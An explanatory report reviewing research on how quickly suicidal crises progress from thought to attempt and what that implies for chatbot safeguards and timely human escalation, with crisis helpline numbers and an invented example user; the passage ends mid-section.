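# How fast suicidal crises escalate in chatbot conversations, and what timely intervention would require

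## What has to happen between a suicidal message and human help?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose products, and their makers did not design them as mental health services. People still use them for mental health, and some of these users write that they want to die. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a representative survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health.

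Anyone in danger now can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom or Ireland, look up a local line in the Find a Helpline directory, or call the local emergency number.

A chatbot can reply to a suicidal message within seconds, but getting human help to the person takes longer because several steps have to happen in sequence. Many suicide attempts happen within minutes of the decision to act. Whether help can arrive in time depends on how long those steps take and how soon the person acts.

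### The stages of a suicidal crisis

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life. It ranges from passive ideation, a wish to be dead with no thought of acting, to active ideation, which may include a detailed plan for how and when to act. Suicidal desire is how much a person wants to die, and suicidal intent is how far the person means to act on that desire. Someone may want very badly to die but not intend to act, for example for the sake of their children. The decision is the moment when the person resolves to act, and an attempt is an act of self-harm with at least some intent to die. Self-harm without that intent is not a suicide attempt, though the two often occur in the same people.

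In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) arrange most of these stages along a line from passive ideation to attempt. They warn that people move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation.

Most people who think of suicide never attempt it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, that even among people clinicians consider at high risk, three or four in a hundred will die by suicide over the next couple of years. This is one clinician's rough estimate, and it counts deaths, not attempts. But it implies that any safeguard will deal mostly with people who would have lived without it, so its false alarms matter too.

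The suicidal process is the time from the first thought of suicide in the current crisis to the attempt. The decision-to-attempt interval is the last part of that process. The intervention window is the time from the first signal that someone else could notice to the attempt. This window is much longer than the decision-to-attempt interval if the person drops hints for days before deciding, but there is no window if the person gives no sign.

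### One evening, minute by minute

Joan is an invented user, and the times in her story are also invented, except for one delay taken from a real trial. She has had passing thoughts of suicide for some weeks. At nine in the evening, after a bad phone call, the thoughts become more serious and she is in danger, but nobody else can tell.

At 9:30, Joan is typing to a chatbot about work when she mentions that her family would be better off without her. The intervention window opens with this remark. Feeling like a burden on others is a recognized warning sign, but Saltz and Leibowicz class such remarks as implicit signals, which are harder to detect than an outright statement. The software does not flag it. Six turns later (a turn is one message from either the user or the chatbot), at 9:38, Joan writes that she has decided to end her life tonight, and the software flags the conversation. The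 detection latency, the delay between the first sign of danger and the flag, is eight minutes.

The flagging software is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic runs a small one on active conversations in its Claude app. When it detects possible suicidal ideation, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. Classifiers can also make mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

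Joan's chatbot replies at once, with sympathy and a crisis line number. This is a cold handoff, because she has to make the call herself. In a warm handoff, the service would connect her directly to a human helper. ChatGPT normally takes no further step toward human help unless the user has named a trusted contact in advance. One participant in the consultations for the Partnership on AI primer suggested that referral might be the right role for a chatbot, which would act as a "gatekeeper", like the laypeople who learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. But the person still has to act on the referral, and some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital.

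Joan reads the number but does not call. For anyone else to reach her, the system has to escalate, which means passing the flagged case to a reviewer, a relative, a crisis line or an emergency service.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) measured how quickly clinicians tried to contact users after an alert in practice. The study followed US adults using Sona, a mental health chatbot backed by a team of human clinicians. A worrying questionnaire answer sent an alert to the team's messaging channel, and in the second of two cohorts, a worrying conversation did too. The first clinician to pick up the alert then telephoned the user. In the second cohort, the first attempt at contact came an average of 11.5 minutes after the alert, with a median of 7 minutes and a range of 1 to 58.

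Those are good times, but they don't cover the whole wait for help. Sona's classifier read each transcript only after the conversation had ended, so if a user disclosed suicidal thoughts early and kept talking for half an hour, no alert would have gone out during that half hour. The chatbot itself had instructions to respond to disclosures during the chat. The measured delay also ended when a clinician tried to make contact, whether or not anyone answered. The team could calculate the delay for only 91 of the cohort's 284 alerts.

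Suppose Joan's case waits 11 minutes for a reviewer, about the Sona average. The reviewer opens it at 9:49, spends three minutes on it, then messages Joan's sister, whom Joan once listed as a contact. The sister is watching television and doesn't see the message until 10:05. She calls, and Joan picks up at 10:07.

From the first noticeable sign to a human voice, that makes 8 + 11 + 3 + 13 + 2 = 37 minutes. In general, the chain works in time only if

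detection + wait for review + review + notice + contact < intervention window.

If Joan's window is an hour long, her sister reaches her with 23 minutes to spare. If it is 20 minutes long, the window closes just after the reviewer opens the case, and the chatbot's reply is the only help Joan gets before then. The reply can lengthen the window if it persuades her to wait, or to go and sit with someone.

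The sum also shows where it is worth saving time. A classifier that caught Joan's first remark would save eight minutes. Having the reviewer telephone her directly, as Sona's clinicians did, would save the 13 minutes the sister spent watching television, but only if Joan answered a call from a stranger.

Clinicians often fail to reach the person. Sona's clinicians reached 25 of the 81 people with alerts in the first cohort (31%) and 73 of 172 in the second (42%), when they also sent text messages. Each step adds delay and can also fail, so the overall chance of reaching someone is the product of the success rates at every step. If software caught 90% of real crises, reviewers correctly passed on 90% of those, and the helper then reached 42%, only about one person in three would get human help, however fast everyone worked.

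A suicidal message may also fail to lead to human help because no clinician is on duty. In the second cohort, clinicians were on duty around the clock, but only five days a week. The researchers gave out their questionnaire during staffed hours, so only 3 of its 234 alerts fell on a weekend. Conversations produced 50 alerts, 8 of them on a weekend.

### How many people this concerns

Most public discussion relies on an estimate from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The post also estimates that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

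The company gave percentages and no head count. The familiar "more than a million" comes from multiplying. OpenAI had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies the same rate to roughly 900 million users and arrives at 1.3 million. (Its count of 12 million suicidal messages looks like a slip: 0.05% of the 2.4 billion messages it assumes is 1.2 million.)

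If a person spent ten minutes on each of 1.2 million users, the human part of Joan's chain would require 200,000 hours of work a week, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers.

OpenAI made its estimate by writing detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, checking its definitions with outside experts, and looking for matching conversations in real ChatGPT traffic. Accurate detection is difficult because the danger is really present in only a small share of users. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a detector sensitive enough to catch a useful share of the true cases will also flag some harmless conversations. Its post gives no error rates for its own detector, and even small errors could distort the estimate. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no signs of danger, those false flags alone would come to about 0.1% of all users, two-thirds of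 the published figure. The detector could also miss real cases. OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis that might "change materially" and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

The 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so Joan's 9:30 remark alone would not have counted. It also misses people who never mention their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. OpenAI did not report how many of the users it counted were in immediate danger or what happened to them afterwards. Multiplying the figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, since the same person may appear in many weeks. The most important gap for timing is that OpenAI published nothing on how many turns or minutes pass between a user's first sign and an explicit statement.

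In the same post, OpenAI reported a test in which its model's answers met the company's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty, and said that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News seems to have misread this result when it reported OpenAI as admitting that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time.

Newer figures of the same kind are hard to find. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September 2026 that more than a million users discuss suicide and self-harm each week, but it used OpenAI's data from the previous autumn. Anthropic has described its classifier but has not published how often it triggers. The company estimates that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", but that category includes ordinary advice and companionship, so it does not show how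 many conversations involve suicide.

Independent researchers have come closest with public chat logs, though their results depend heavily on definitions. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% touched on mental health in any way. Neither figure isolates suicidal crises, and the higher one may be too high, because in a validation sample the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that human reviewers had judged unrelated to mental health, an error rate as large as the estimate.

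Asking people directly about thoughts of death or self-harm yields much higher rates than waiting for them to mention such thoughts. In the first Sona cohort, 81 of 624 adults (13%) reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves in the past two weeks. In the second, which Glasner and colleagues limited to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% did. Both groups were online research volunteers, so the rates may not apply to chatbot users in general. The question also includes passive thoughts of death and thoughts of self-harm without any wish to die.

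Few of the people whom the clinicians could reach were in immediate danger. In the second cohort, the clinicians completed 71 fuller assessments. They found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempt in 30, and recent thoughts or a past attempt but no current suicidal thoughts in 40. In the remaining assessment, the person had current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. That person had set off an alert a month earlier, and the clinicians had tried phone, email and text without an answer. After the second alert, the person replied by text. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and local police met the person, who denied any intent to act and received information about nearby services.

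## How quickly do people move from a suicidal thought to an attempt?

Nearly everything researchers know about the speed of a suicidal crisis comes from people who survived an attempt and later described how long it had taken. Their answers range from seconds to decades, mostly because interviewers measure from different starting points. In Joan's case, the starting point could be her decision, the phone call at nine, the weeks of passing thoughts before the call, or the first time she ever thought of suicide.

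### From the decision to the attempt

*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) is one source of the often-repeated figure of ten minutes. The study covered 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, all seen by the same interviewer within three days of a suicide attempt. The interviewer asked how long before the attempt their first "current and persisting" suicidal thoughts had begun, and how long before it they had decided to act. Sixty-one patients (74.4%) said they had made the decision ten minutes or less before the attempt.

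Simon and colleagues found longer intervals in 2001 when they asked people who had nearly died in an attempt how much time had passed between deciding and acting. According to Means Matter's *When?*, a web page from a Harvard suicide prevention project, 24% said less than five minutes and another 47% said between five minutes and an hour. That leaves 29% who took longer than an hour. The share who acted within ten minutes could be anywhere from 24% to 71%. Means Matter gives neither the number of people nor the delay before the interviews, so the result is hard to compare with the Austrian one.

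Ricardo Cáceda, a psychiatrist at Stony Brook University, and colleagues studied 57 people who had recently attempted suicide. ScienceAlert reported that most of them had acted either less than five minutes or more than three hours after deciding. The time they had spent thinking about suicide followed the same pattern. In Dolan's *Perception of time slowing may influence the suicidal process* (2021), Cáceda said that about half of people act within ten minutes of deciding.

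When answers are split like this, an average can be badly misleading. If half of a group acted after two minutes and the other half after six hours, the mean would be about three hours, even though nobody took close to that long.

*Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study, based on interviews with 15 patients at a psychiatric hospital within three months of a suicide attempt. Twelve described the decision as sudden, including one who said it "took seconds". Thirteen had been torn between wanting to live and wanting to die beforehand, some for hours and others for years. The researchers were testing a theory, which one of them had helped to develop, that a period of wavering ends abruptly in a decision. They began their analysis with "sudden decision to die" as one of their categories, so they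 may have been readier to notice accounts that fit.

### From the first thought of the crisis

For many people, the whole process from suicidal thought to attempt is much longer than the interval between decision and attempt. In Innsbruck, 39 of the 82 patients (47.6%) said the whole process took ten minutes or less, while 61 acted within ten minutes of deciding. So 22 patients had thought about suicide for more than ten minutes but acted quickly once they had decided. A second, smaller cluster of patients had been having suicidal thoughts for at least a day.

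Deisenhammer and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. Williams and Pollock reported that half of the people who had attempted suicide said they had thought about it for no more than an hour beforehand. Pearson and colleagues interviewed young women in China, 40% of whom had considered harming themselves for ten minutes or less.

Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues studied people in India who had attempted suicide in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*. The median reported duration was 30 minutes, and the middle half of the answers fell between five minutes and two hours. The process lasted more than two hours for 75 people (23.5%), which implies a sample of about 320. These 75 were more likely than the others to have a mood disorder and less likely to have been intoxicated during the attempt.

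The largest study, *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015), measured the time from suicidal thought to attempt in days. It covered 2,274 people who came to emergency departments in Iwate, Japan, over 12 years. Psychiatrists talked to the patients, their families, paramedics and others to establish when the suicidal thoughts had begun. They had begun on the day of the attempt for 59.7% of patients, two to seven days before for 21.6%, and more than a week before for 18.6%. "The same day" could mean ten minutes or fifteen hours, so the Japanese figure neither confirms nor contradicts the Austrian one, but it does show that about four in ten of these patients had been thinking of suicide since at least the day before.

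All of these studies recruited people who had already reached a hospital. *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, Allen and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,744 people enrolled in the waiting rooms of US military clinics, who were telephoned 6 and 12 months later. Fifty-two reported suicidal behavior since enrolling, a category that included attempts that they or someone else had stopped at the last minute. Of these, 30 (57.7%) said their suicidal thoughts or plans began on the day of the behavior or later.

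That share is close to the Japanese one, but nine of the 30 said that the thoughts or plans had started after the behavior. Such thoughts should come before an act that involves some intent to die, so some of the dates are probably wrong. The researchers also had no follow-up data for about a third of the people they enrolled.

### From the first suicidal thought ever

In *The forever decision*, Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) describe a process that often lasts for years. They interviewed 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide within the previous 12 months. The participants were 33 on average when interviewed, and half had first had suicidal thoughts by age 15. Most had also worked out how they might act long before the attempt; the median gap was six years.

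In the same interviews, about a quarter of the participants had suicidal thoughts, weighed them, decided to act and made an attempt, all within a week. Two did so within 30 minutes. One woman had long had a plan ready but decided to act only an hour before her attempt, after a disappointing test result. She wondered whether to call the attempt impulsive. Her crisis lasted either years or an hour, depending on when one starts counting.

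*Clarifying the Pathway to Suicide* (Millner, 2015), a Harvard doctoral dissertation, divides the route from first thinking about suicide to attempting it into separate planning steps and records when each one happened. The vast majority of steps happened within two weeks of the attempt, and most within 12 hours, though their order and timing varied a lot from person to person.

Millner and colleagues later published a timeline of this kind for 30 psychiatric inpatients aged 18 to 35, all interviewed within two weeks of an attempt. Heesen and colleagues, who based their interviews on the same approach, compared the results. In both groups, people had first thought about suicide and chosen how to act years before the attempt. The thoughts had become continuous a median of two weeks before the attempt in Millner's group and two months before it in Heesen's Dutch group. Heesen and colleagues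 suggest that recruitment may explain the difference, since most of their participants had volunteered after a social media appeal. Of their 27 participants, 23 had also made earlier attempts, so the group may represent people with long-lasting suicidal thoughts better than people in a first crisis.

The long and short figures are compatible because someone can think about suicide on and off for ten years, take most of the practical steps on the last day and decide in the last few minutes.

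The survivors' interviews can't show that a suicidal thought usually leads to an attempt within minutes, because everyone interviewed had made an attempt. Surveys of the wider population can show how often thoughts lead to attempts. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, found that 17.0% of the young people who had ever had suicidal thoughts made an attempt within the same year as the first thought, and 25.8% had done so by the fifth year. Roughly three-quarters had made no attempt by then, even though two-thirds of those who had suicidal thoughts reported having them for more than a year.

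### How reliable is the ten-minute figure?

All of these durations come from memory, and the time between the event and the question differs greatly.

| Study | People | Longest delay before the question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuka and colleagues | 2,274 emergency patients, Japan | Asked during the emergency visit | 59.7% had their first thoughts the same day |
| Deisenhammer and colleagues | 82 hospital patients, Austria | 3 days | 47.6% within 10 minutes of the first current thought, 74.4% within 10 minutes of the decision |
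| Qaderi-Bagajan and colleagues | 15 hospital patients, Iran | 3 months | 12 described a sudden decision |
| Bryan and colleagues | 52 clinic patients, United States | About 12 months | 57.7% dated thoughts or plans to the same day or later |
| Heesen and colleagues | 27 volunteers, Netherlands | 12 months | Median of 6 years from choosing how to act to the attempt |

Deisenhammer and colleagues in Innsbruck interviewed people quickly to limit forgetting, and their figures are among the better ones in that respect. But people can misjudge how long something took even when the memory is fresh. The quartiles in the Indian study are 5, 30 and 120 minutes, which suggests that people gave round numbers. The shortest answer reported in the Innsbruck study is "10 minutes or less", so its data can't distinguish a decision made in seconds from one made in nine minutes.

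A crisis may also distort the sense of time. In a time-estimation task, Cáceda's team found that people who had acted within three hours of deciding tended to experience time as passing more slowly than those who had waited longer. If people also remember the crisis this way, five minutes might be recalled as fifteen, and the true intervals would be even shorter than the reported ones. Other errors could make the reported intervals too short. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did, consciously or not. Someone ashamed of having planned an attempt might describe it as a sudden impulse.

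In the Austrian data, 29 of the 39 patients who reported a process of ten minutes or less said they had been in contact with another person during it. That is a surprisingly high share for such a short period. Some crises may have started during a phone call or an argument, and a few patients did mention arguments. But some patients may have had a longer period in mind when they answered the question about contact.

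The sample was also small, at 82 patients, so chance alone puts a margin of about 11 percentage points on either side of the 47.6%. Two-thirds of the patients had attempted suicide before. I'd treat "ten minutes" as a sign that very short crises are common, since several studies in different countries agree on that, but the exact share is much less certain.

### What about people who died?

Survivors' accounts may not represent people who died, since there is reason to think the two groups differ. In Innsbruck, patients whose suicidal process had lasted more than ten minutes averaged 17.2 on a scale of suicidal intent, compared with 13.1 for the faster group. In Iwate, 3.3% of people whose thoughts had begun more than a week before the attempt died, compared with 1.2% of those whose thoughts had begun the same day.

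*Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means*, a 2025 study of 273 patients with schizophrenia at the same Japanese hospital, also examined how dangerous the attempts were. Doctors classed the attempt as highly dangerous for 46% of patients whose suicidal thoughts had begun on the day of the attempt and 66% of those whose thoughts had begun earlier. The two Japanese studies cover overlapping years, so they are not fully independent.

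These differences suggest that interviews with survivors overstate how often fatal crises are short. The Iwate data also lack timing for most of the deaths. Otsuka and colleagues left 544 people out of the main analysis because nobody could establish when their suicidal thoughts had begun. Fifty-two of those people died, compared with 36 of the 2,274 people in the main analysis, and there is no good way to estimate the missing times.

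*Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* seems to go too far in treating it as well established that people who die by suicide have premeditated for weeks, months or even years. Sixteen of the 36 people who died in the main Iwate analysis had reportedly had their first suicidal thoughts that day. Simon's participants had nearly died, and most of them still reported an hour or less between decision and attempt. According to *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide*, a 2024 overview, some deaths follow an argument within minutes, and many others follow long preparation that even close relatives didn't notice.

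In a study of official investigation reports cited by Means Matter, a third of the young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a breakup, within the previous 24 hours. But this doesn't show when their suicidal thoughts began, because the crisis may have been the last of many.

### Are fast attempts impulsive?

Researchers often call a fast attempt impulsive. The word can mean that the person decided quickly, had no plan, or has an impulsive temperament. Much of the dispute comes from treating these meanings as the same.

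Temperament explains little about how quickly people move from a suicidal thought to an attempt. The fast and slow groups in Innsbruck averaged 66.2 and 63.2 on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire, a difference that could easily be chance. *A Pre-Adolescent and Adolescent Clinical Sample Study about Suicidal Ideation, Suicide Attempt* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, who found that people who had made more impulsive attempts did not score significantly higher on tests of impulsiveness. They also found similar levels of impulsiveness in people who had attempted suicide and people who had only thought about it.

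Studies disagree on whether people who have attempted suicide are more impulsive than those who have only had suicidal thoughts. *Exploring risk and protective factors which distinguish suicidal and self-harm behaviours*, a 2025 review of research on young people, covers eleven studies that measured impulsiveness. Four found more of it among those who had attempted suicide, six found no difference, and one found a difference only in perseverance. Cáceda's team found higher impulsiveness in patients who had recently attempted suicide, but it compared them with depressed patients who had not shown recent suicidal behavior.

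Part of the disagreement may come from the order in which researchers ask their questions. Millner found that people who had attempted suicide rated themselves as more impulsive than people with suicidal thoughts alone, but only if they answered questions about suicide before the impulsiveness questionnaire. Perhaps recalling an attempt leads people to see themselves as impulsive.

Whether an attempt counts as planned also depends on how people are asked about planning. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 176 people with suicidal thoughts but no history of acting on them said they had never made a plan. Yet about 65% of them had thought about how they would do it, and 29% of those who answered a further question had taken some preparatory action. If researchers asked only whether they had ever made a plan, all 176 would be recorded as having no plan.

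Jobes and Joiner offer a more specific explanation for apparently unplanned attempts. A person may make a plan in one crisis, put it aside when the crisis passes, and return to it in a later one. The later attempt then looks sudden, although the person planned it months or years before. The Dutch woman who decided an hour before her attempt fits this account well.

Bryan and colleagues used data from their 52 patients to test whether old plans explain fast attempts. If they do, people whose crisis escalated within a day should be more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior, but 21 of the 30 people in the fast group had such a history (70%), compared with 17 of the 22 in the slower group (77%). Seven people in the fast group reported no earlier suicidal thoughts in their lives. The researchers concluded that rapid escalation does not depend on earlier experience of suicidal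 thoughts or behavior.

That conclusion is tentative because the sample is so small. Even with a 70% rate, shelved plans could explain most fast attempts, whether or not slow attempts have an equally long history behind them. Jobes and Joiner's explanation is harder to apply to the seven people who reported no earlier thoughts, unless those people had forgotten or did not want to say. Bryan and colleagues also cite a survey of adults who had attempted suicide in the past month, about 12% of whom said they had never had suicidal thoughts. Taken literally, this means they attempted suicide without thinking about it first, so some of them probably had thoughts they considered too brief to count.

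People may often make a suicide plan, set it aside, and return to it in a later crisis. This possibility matters for safeguards because someone who mentions an old plan on a calm day may already have done the planning that would otherwise take time in the next crisis.

### Could anyone have noticed?

Many people in these studies were in touch with someone during the suicidal process. In Innsbruck, 80 of the 82 patients said they could have contacted somebody between the first thought and the attempt, and 63 did, mostly by telephone and mostly with a partner, relatives or friends. Sixteen told the other person they wished to die, and 25 felt they had given at least a hint.

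Even if those two groups don't overlap, they total 41 people, so at least half of the patients did not recall giving any sign. The researchers had only the patients' side of these conversations, so they couldn't tell how many of the hints were clear enough for anyone to catch. The interviews also date from 2004 and 2005, before today's chatbots, and can't show whether a person who tells nobody would tell a chatbot.

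People whose crises develop more slowly seem to be easier to notice as well as easier to reach in time. In Iwate, 69% of the patients whose suicidal thoughts had begun that day had consulted nobody beforehand, compared with 50% of those whose thoughts had lasted more than a week. Kattimani and colleagues found that people whose suicidal process had lasted more than two hours were more likely to have seen a health professional recently. Screening people well in advance would miss many of the faster cases. Only 11 of Bryan's 30 had screened positive for suicide risk when they joined the study.

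Contact can still make a difference shortly before an attempt. Some of the Dutch survivors described a kind of tunnel vision beforehand, and a few said something unexpected had interrupted it, such as another person turning up or a smartwatch vibrating with a friend's call.

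## How long does high risk last, and what signs come with it?

Interviews with survivors rely on their memory of the crisis. To follow suicidal thoughts as they happen, researchers send people short surveys on their phones several times a day for weeks or months, a method called ecological momentary assessment. It relies much less on memory and also captures the many periods of suicidal thinking that pass without an attempt.

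### How long do suicidal thoughts stay strong?

Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), followed 105 adults for up to 42 days. All had reported active suicidal thoughts in the week before they joined, and about two-thirds had attempted suicide. Their phones prompted them to complete a survey five times a day, with at least 90 minutes between prompts. On up to four days a week, one or two of these surveys were followed immediately by six very short ones, ten minutes apart. Each survey asked people to rate their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so "right now", from 0 to 10. Participants completed 20,255 surveys.

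Zero was the most common answer, and was the usual rating of desire for 59 of the 105 participants and of intent for 78. Coppersmith told the Harvard Gazette in *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023) that even people who were recently suicidal are "not thinking of suicide most of the time".

The simplest way to measure an episode is to time it from when a person's rating rises above its usual level to the first survey that shows it back to normal. This works for people whose ratings seldom change. In 26 people who rarely reported any intent, the researchers counted 67 episodes with a median length of 49 minutes. Episodes of desire, which they could count in only nine people, had a median length of 1.2 hours. These figures could be too high, because someone may have recovered before the next survey. But the researchers also left out episodes that ended overnight, which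 may have included some of the longest.

It is harder to tell where one episode ends and the next begins for people whose ratings moved up and down all the time, so the researchers used a state-switching model. It sorts answers into three states: low (0 to 3), mild (4 to 7) and severe (8 to 10). The researchers assumed that a person's chance of leaving a given state at any moment is constant, however long they have been in it. They then estimated the chances that best fit the switches in the real answers, accounting for the number of minutes between surveys.

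The chance of leaving the severe state determines the average length of a stay. If people leave once for every three hours they spend in it, the average is three hours. The share of stays that last longer than a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average. With a three-hour average, about 72% of stays last more than one hour, half last more than about two hours, and 14% last more than six hours.

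Coppersmith and colleagues combined all the surveys and estimated that severe desire and severe intent each lasted about three hours on average. Mild states lasted one to two hours, and low states lasted 17 to 19. So in this group, someone who got through a bad evening could easily face another bad spell the next day.

### Why do occasional checks miss the peaks?

The estimates changed greatly when the researchers ran the same model on only the widely spaced surveys, or on only those less than 90 minutes apart.

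| State | Widely spaced surveys only | All surveys | Closely spaced surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild desire | 5.6 hours | 1.9 hours | 0.84 hours |
| Severe desire | 9.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Mild intent | 4.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.49 hours |
| Severe intent | 9.4 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.2 hours |

Sparse surveys can miss a peak entirely. If a person's desire is severe for 1.4 hours and the surveys come six hours apart, the chance that any survey falls within the peak is 1.4 divided by 6, or about 23%. Sparse surveys can also make a peak look too long. Someone who reports severe desire at noon and again at six may appear to have had six bad hours in a row, even if they felt much better from one until five.

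The bursts detected high intent that the regular surveys had missed. Thirty-one participants rated their intent at 8 or higher at least once, and six of them did so only during a burst. (The paper describes this as finding 19% more participants, but six is 19% of all 31, and the increase over the 25 already found by the regular surveys is 24%.) The researchers also counted 74 high-risk answers in bursts that had begun with a regular survey showing lower intent. A person can therefore give a fairly reassuring answer and be at high risk within the hour.

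The 1.4-hour figure may be too short. When someone wavers between 7 and 8, the model counts each drop to 7 as the end of a stay in the severe state, even if the person feels much the same throughout. Surveys ten minutes apart catch far more of this wavering. But the model already allows for the gaps between surveys, so if its assumptions were right, both sets of surveys should have given roughly the same answer. Perhaps people have quick ups and downs on top of slower waves, which a model with a constant chance of leaving the state can't describe. The paper's broader summary, that elevated states last one to three hours on average, is safer than any single number in the table.

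### Does desire rise before intent?

Coppersmith and colleagues also used a second model to estimate how well a rating predicts another some hours later. Current desire helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours, but intent predicted later intent for only two to three hours. High desire also tended to come before higher intent, most strongly at a gap of two to three hours. High intent did not predict a later rise in desire.

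The researchers suggest that the time between a rise in desire and a rise in intent could be a window for intervention. A safeguard that detected how much Joan wanted to die might have a couple of hours before she was likely to act. This is only an average pattern, however, and the survivors who described a crisis of ten minutes or less would not have had that much time.

The paper concludes that intent passes more quickly than desire, and the second model and the figures for mild states support this. But in the full data, severe intent lasted about as long as severe desire (3.03 hours for intent and 2.97 for desire). These data therefore give no good reason to expect that very strong intent, when someone reports it, will fade sooner than very strong desire.

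The surveys did not record suicidal behavior, so they can't show how long a person has before an attempt. The authors say nobody yet knows how these rapid changes relate to suicidal behavior. Someone could spend two hours in a severe state, then decide to attempt suicide and act five minutes later, so three hours of high risk does not mean there are three hours to send help. The finding is more useful for deciding how long somebody should stay with the person after reaching them, since intent will often have fallen a few hours later.

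Real-time records of suicide attempts are rare. *Real-time digital monitoring of a suicide attempt by a hospital patient* (Coppersmith, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is an entire paper about a single case.

### What have newer studies added?

Recent surveys confirm that suicidal thoughts can change within a day, but they also show that people differ widely. Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, surveyed 51 psychiatric inpatients aged 12 to 18 seven times a day for a week. About 42% of the variation in their suicidal thoughts came from changes within each person, and the rest from lasting differences between people. Some patients' thoughts barely changed all week. Active suicidal thoughts changed by more than four points, on a scale from 2 to 10, between only 2% of consecutive surveys.

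These results look steadier than Coppersmith's, but the hospitals had excluded patients at acute risk, and the surveys were at least an hour apart. *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who had recently left hospital, with suicidal thoughts fairly steady in the group as a whole but following very different courses from one person to the next. In *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* (2025), 14 patients reported suicidal thoughts in 521 of 3,253 surveys over about 11 months, with wide variation between months and between people. A safeguard tuned to the average user could easily misjudge someone who always rates their suicidal thoughts at 6, or someone whose rating rises from 0 to 9 in an afternoon.

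The young inpatients in Germany had stronger active suicidal thoughts in the evening than earlier in the day. Their surveys stopped at 9 p.m., so the study has no data on later hours. Being alone made no measurable difference.

Researchers have also started to predict suicide attempts from surveys like these. Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance*, a university news report from September 2026, describes how a team led by the Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock followed more than 600 adults and young people after emergency psychiatric treatment or a hospital stay. Participants could answer up to six surveys a day for three months, then one a day for three more. The team used over 77,000 surveys, and details such as how long people took to respond, to predict 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened.

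That is a big improvement on forecasts that cover six months or a year. But the news report gives no false-alarm rate, and without one the 75% is hard to judge, since a system that flagged every participant every week would catch all the attempts. According to the report, the team also predicted 87% of "suicide-related events", which include hospital stays meant to prevent an attempt. The study had an alert system that let staff step in when someone reported high intent, so some of those hospital stays may have resulted from the same answers used for the prediction.

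Agitation was a much stronger sign than depression in this study. Each extra point of agitation on the 0-to-10 scale was associated with an 11% higher likelihood of an attempt. If that increase compounds, someone at 10 would be about 2.8 times as likely to attempt suicide as someone at 0. That difference helps to identify a week of higher risk, but it is far too small to identify the hour when an attempt is likely.

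Some teams collect signals without asking questions. *Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* (2025) tracked the phone locations of 186 high-risk adolescents. After a week in which they spent more time at home than usual, their odds of a suicide attempt, emergency visit or psychiatric hospital stay in the following week were twice as high.

*Smartphone screen time and suicide risk in daily life* (2025) looked at a shorter period. Its 79 adult participants let researchers capture their screens every five seconds during phone use, producing about 7.5 million screenshots. When participants used their phones more than usual, their suicide risk tended to be higher over the next three hours. Yet phone use more than three hours earlier was associated with less suicidal desire and planning. Phone use might be a sign of distress or a way of coping with it, so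 a long late-night chatbot conversation is weak evidence of risk unless its content is known.

### What changes in the last six hours?

The phone surveys recorded few suicide attempts, so researchers use case-crossover studies to find out which signs appear just before one. These studies compare the hours before an attempt with earlier hours in the same person's life, so stable traits such as sex, upbringing or a long-standing diagnosis can't explain a difference between the two periods.

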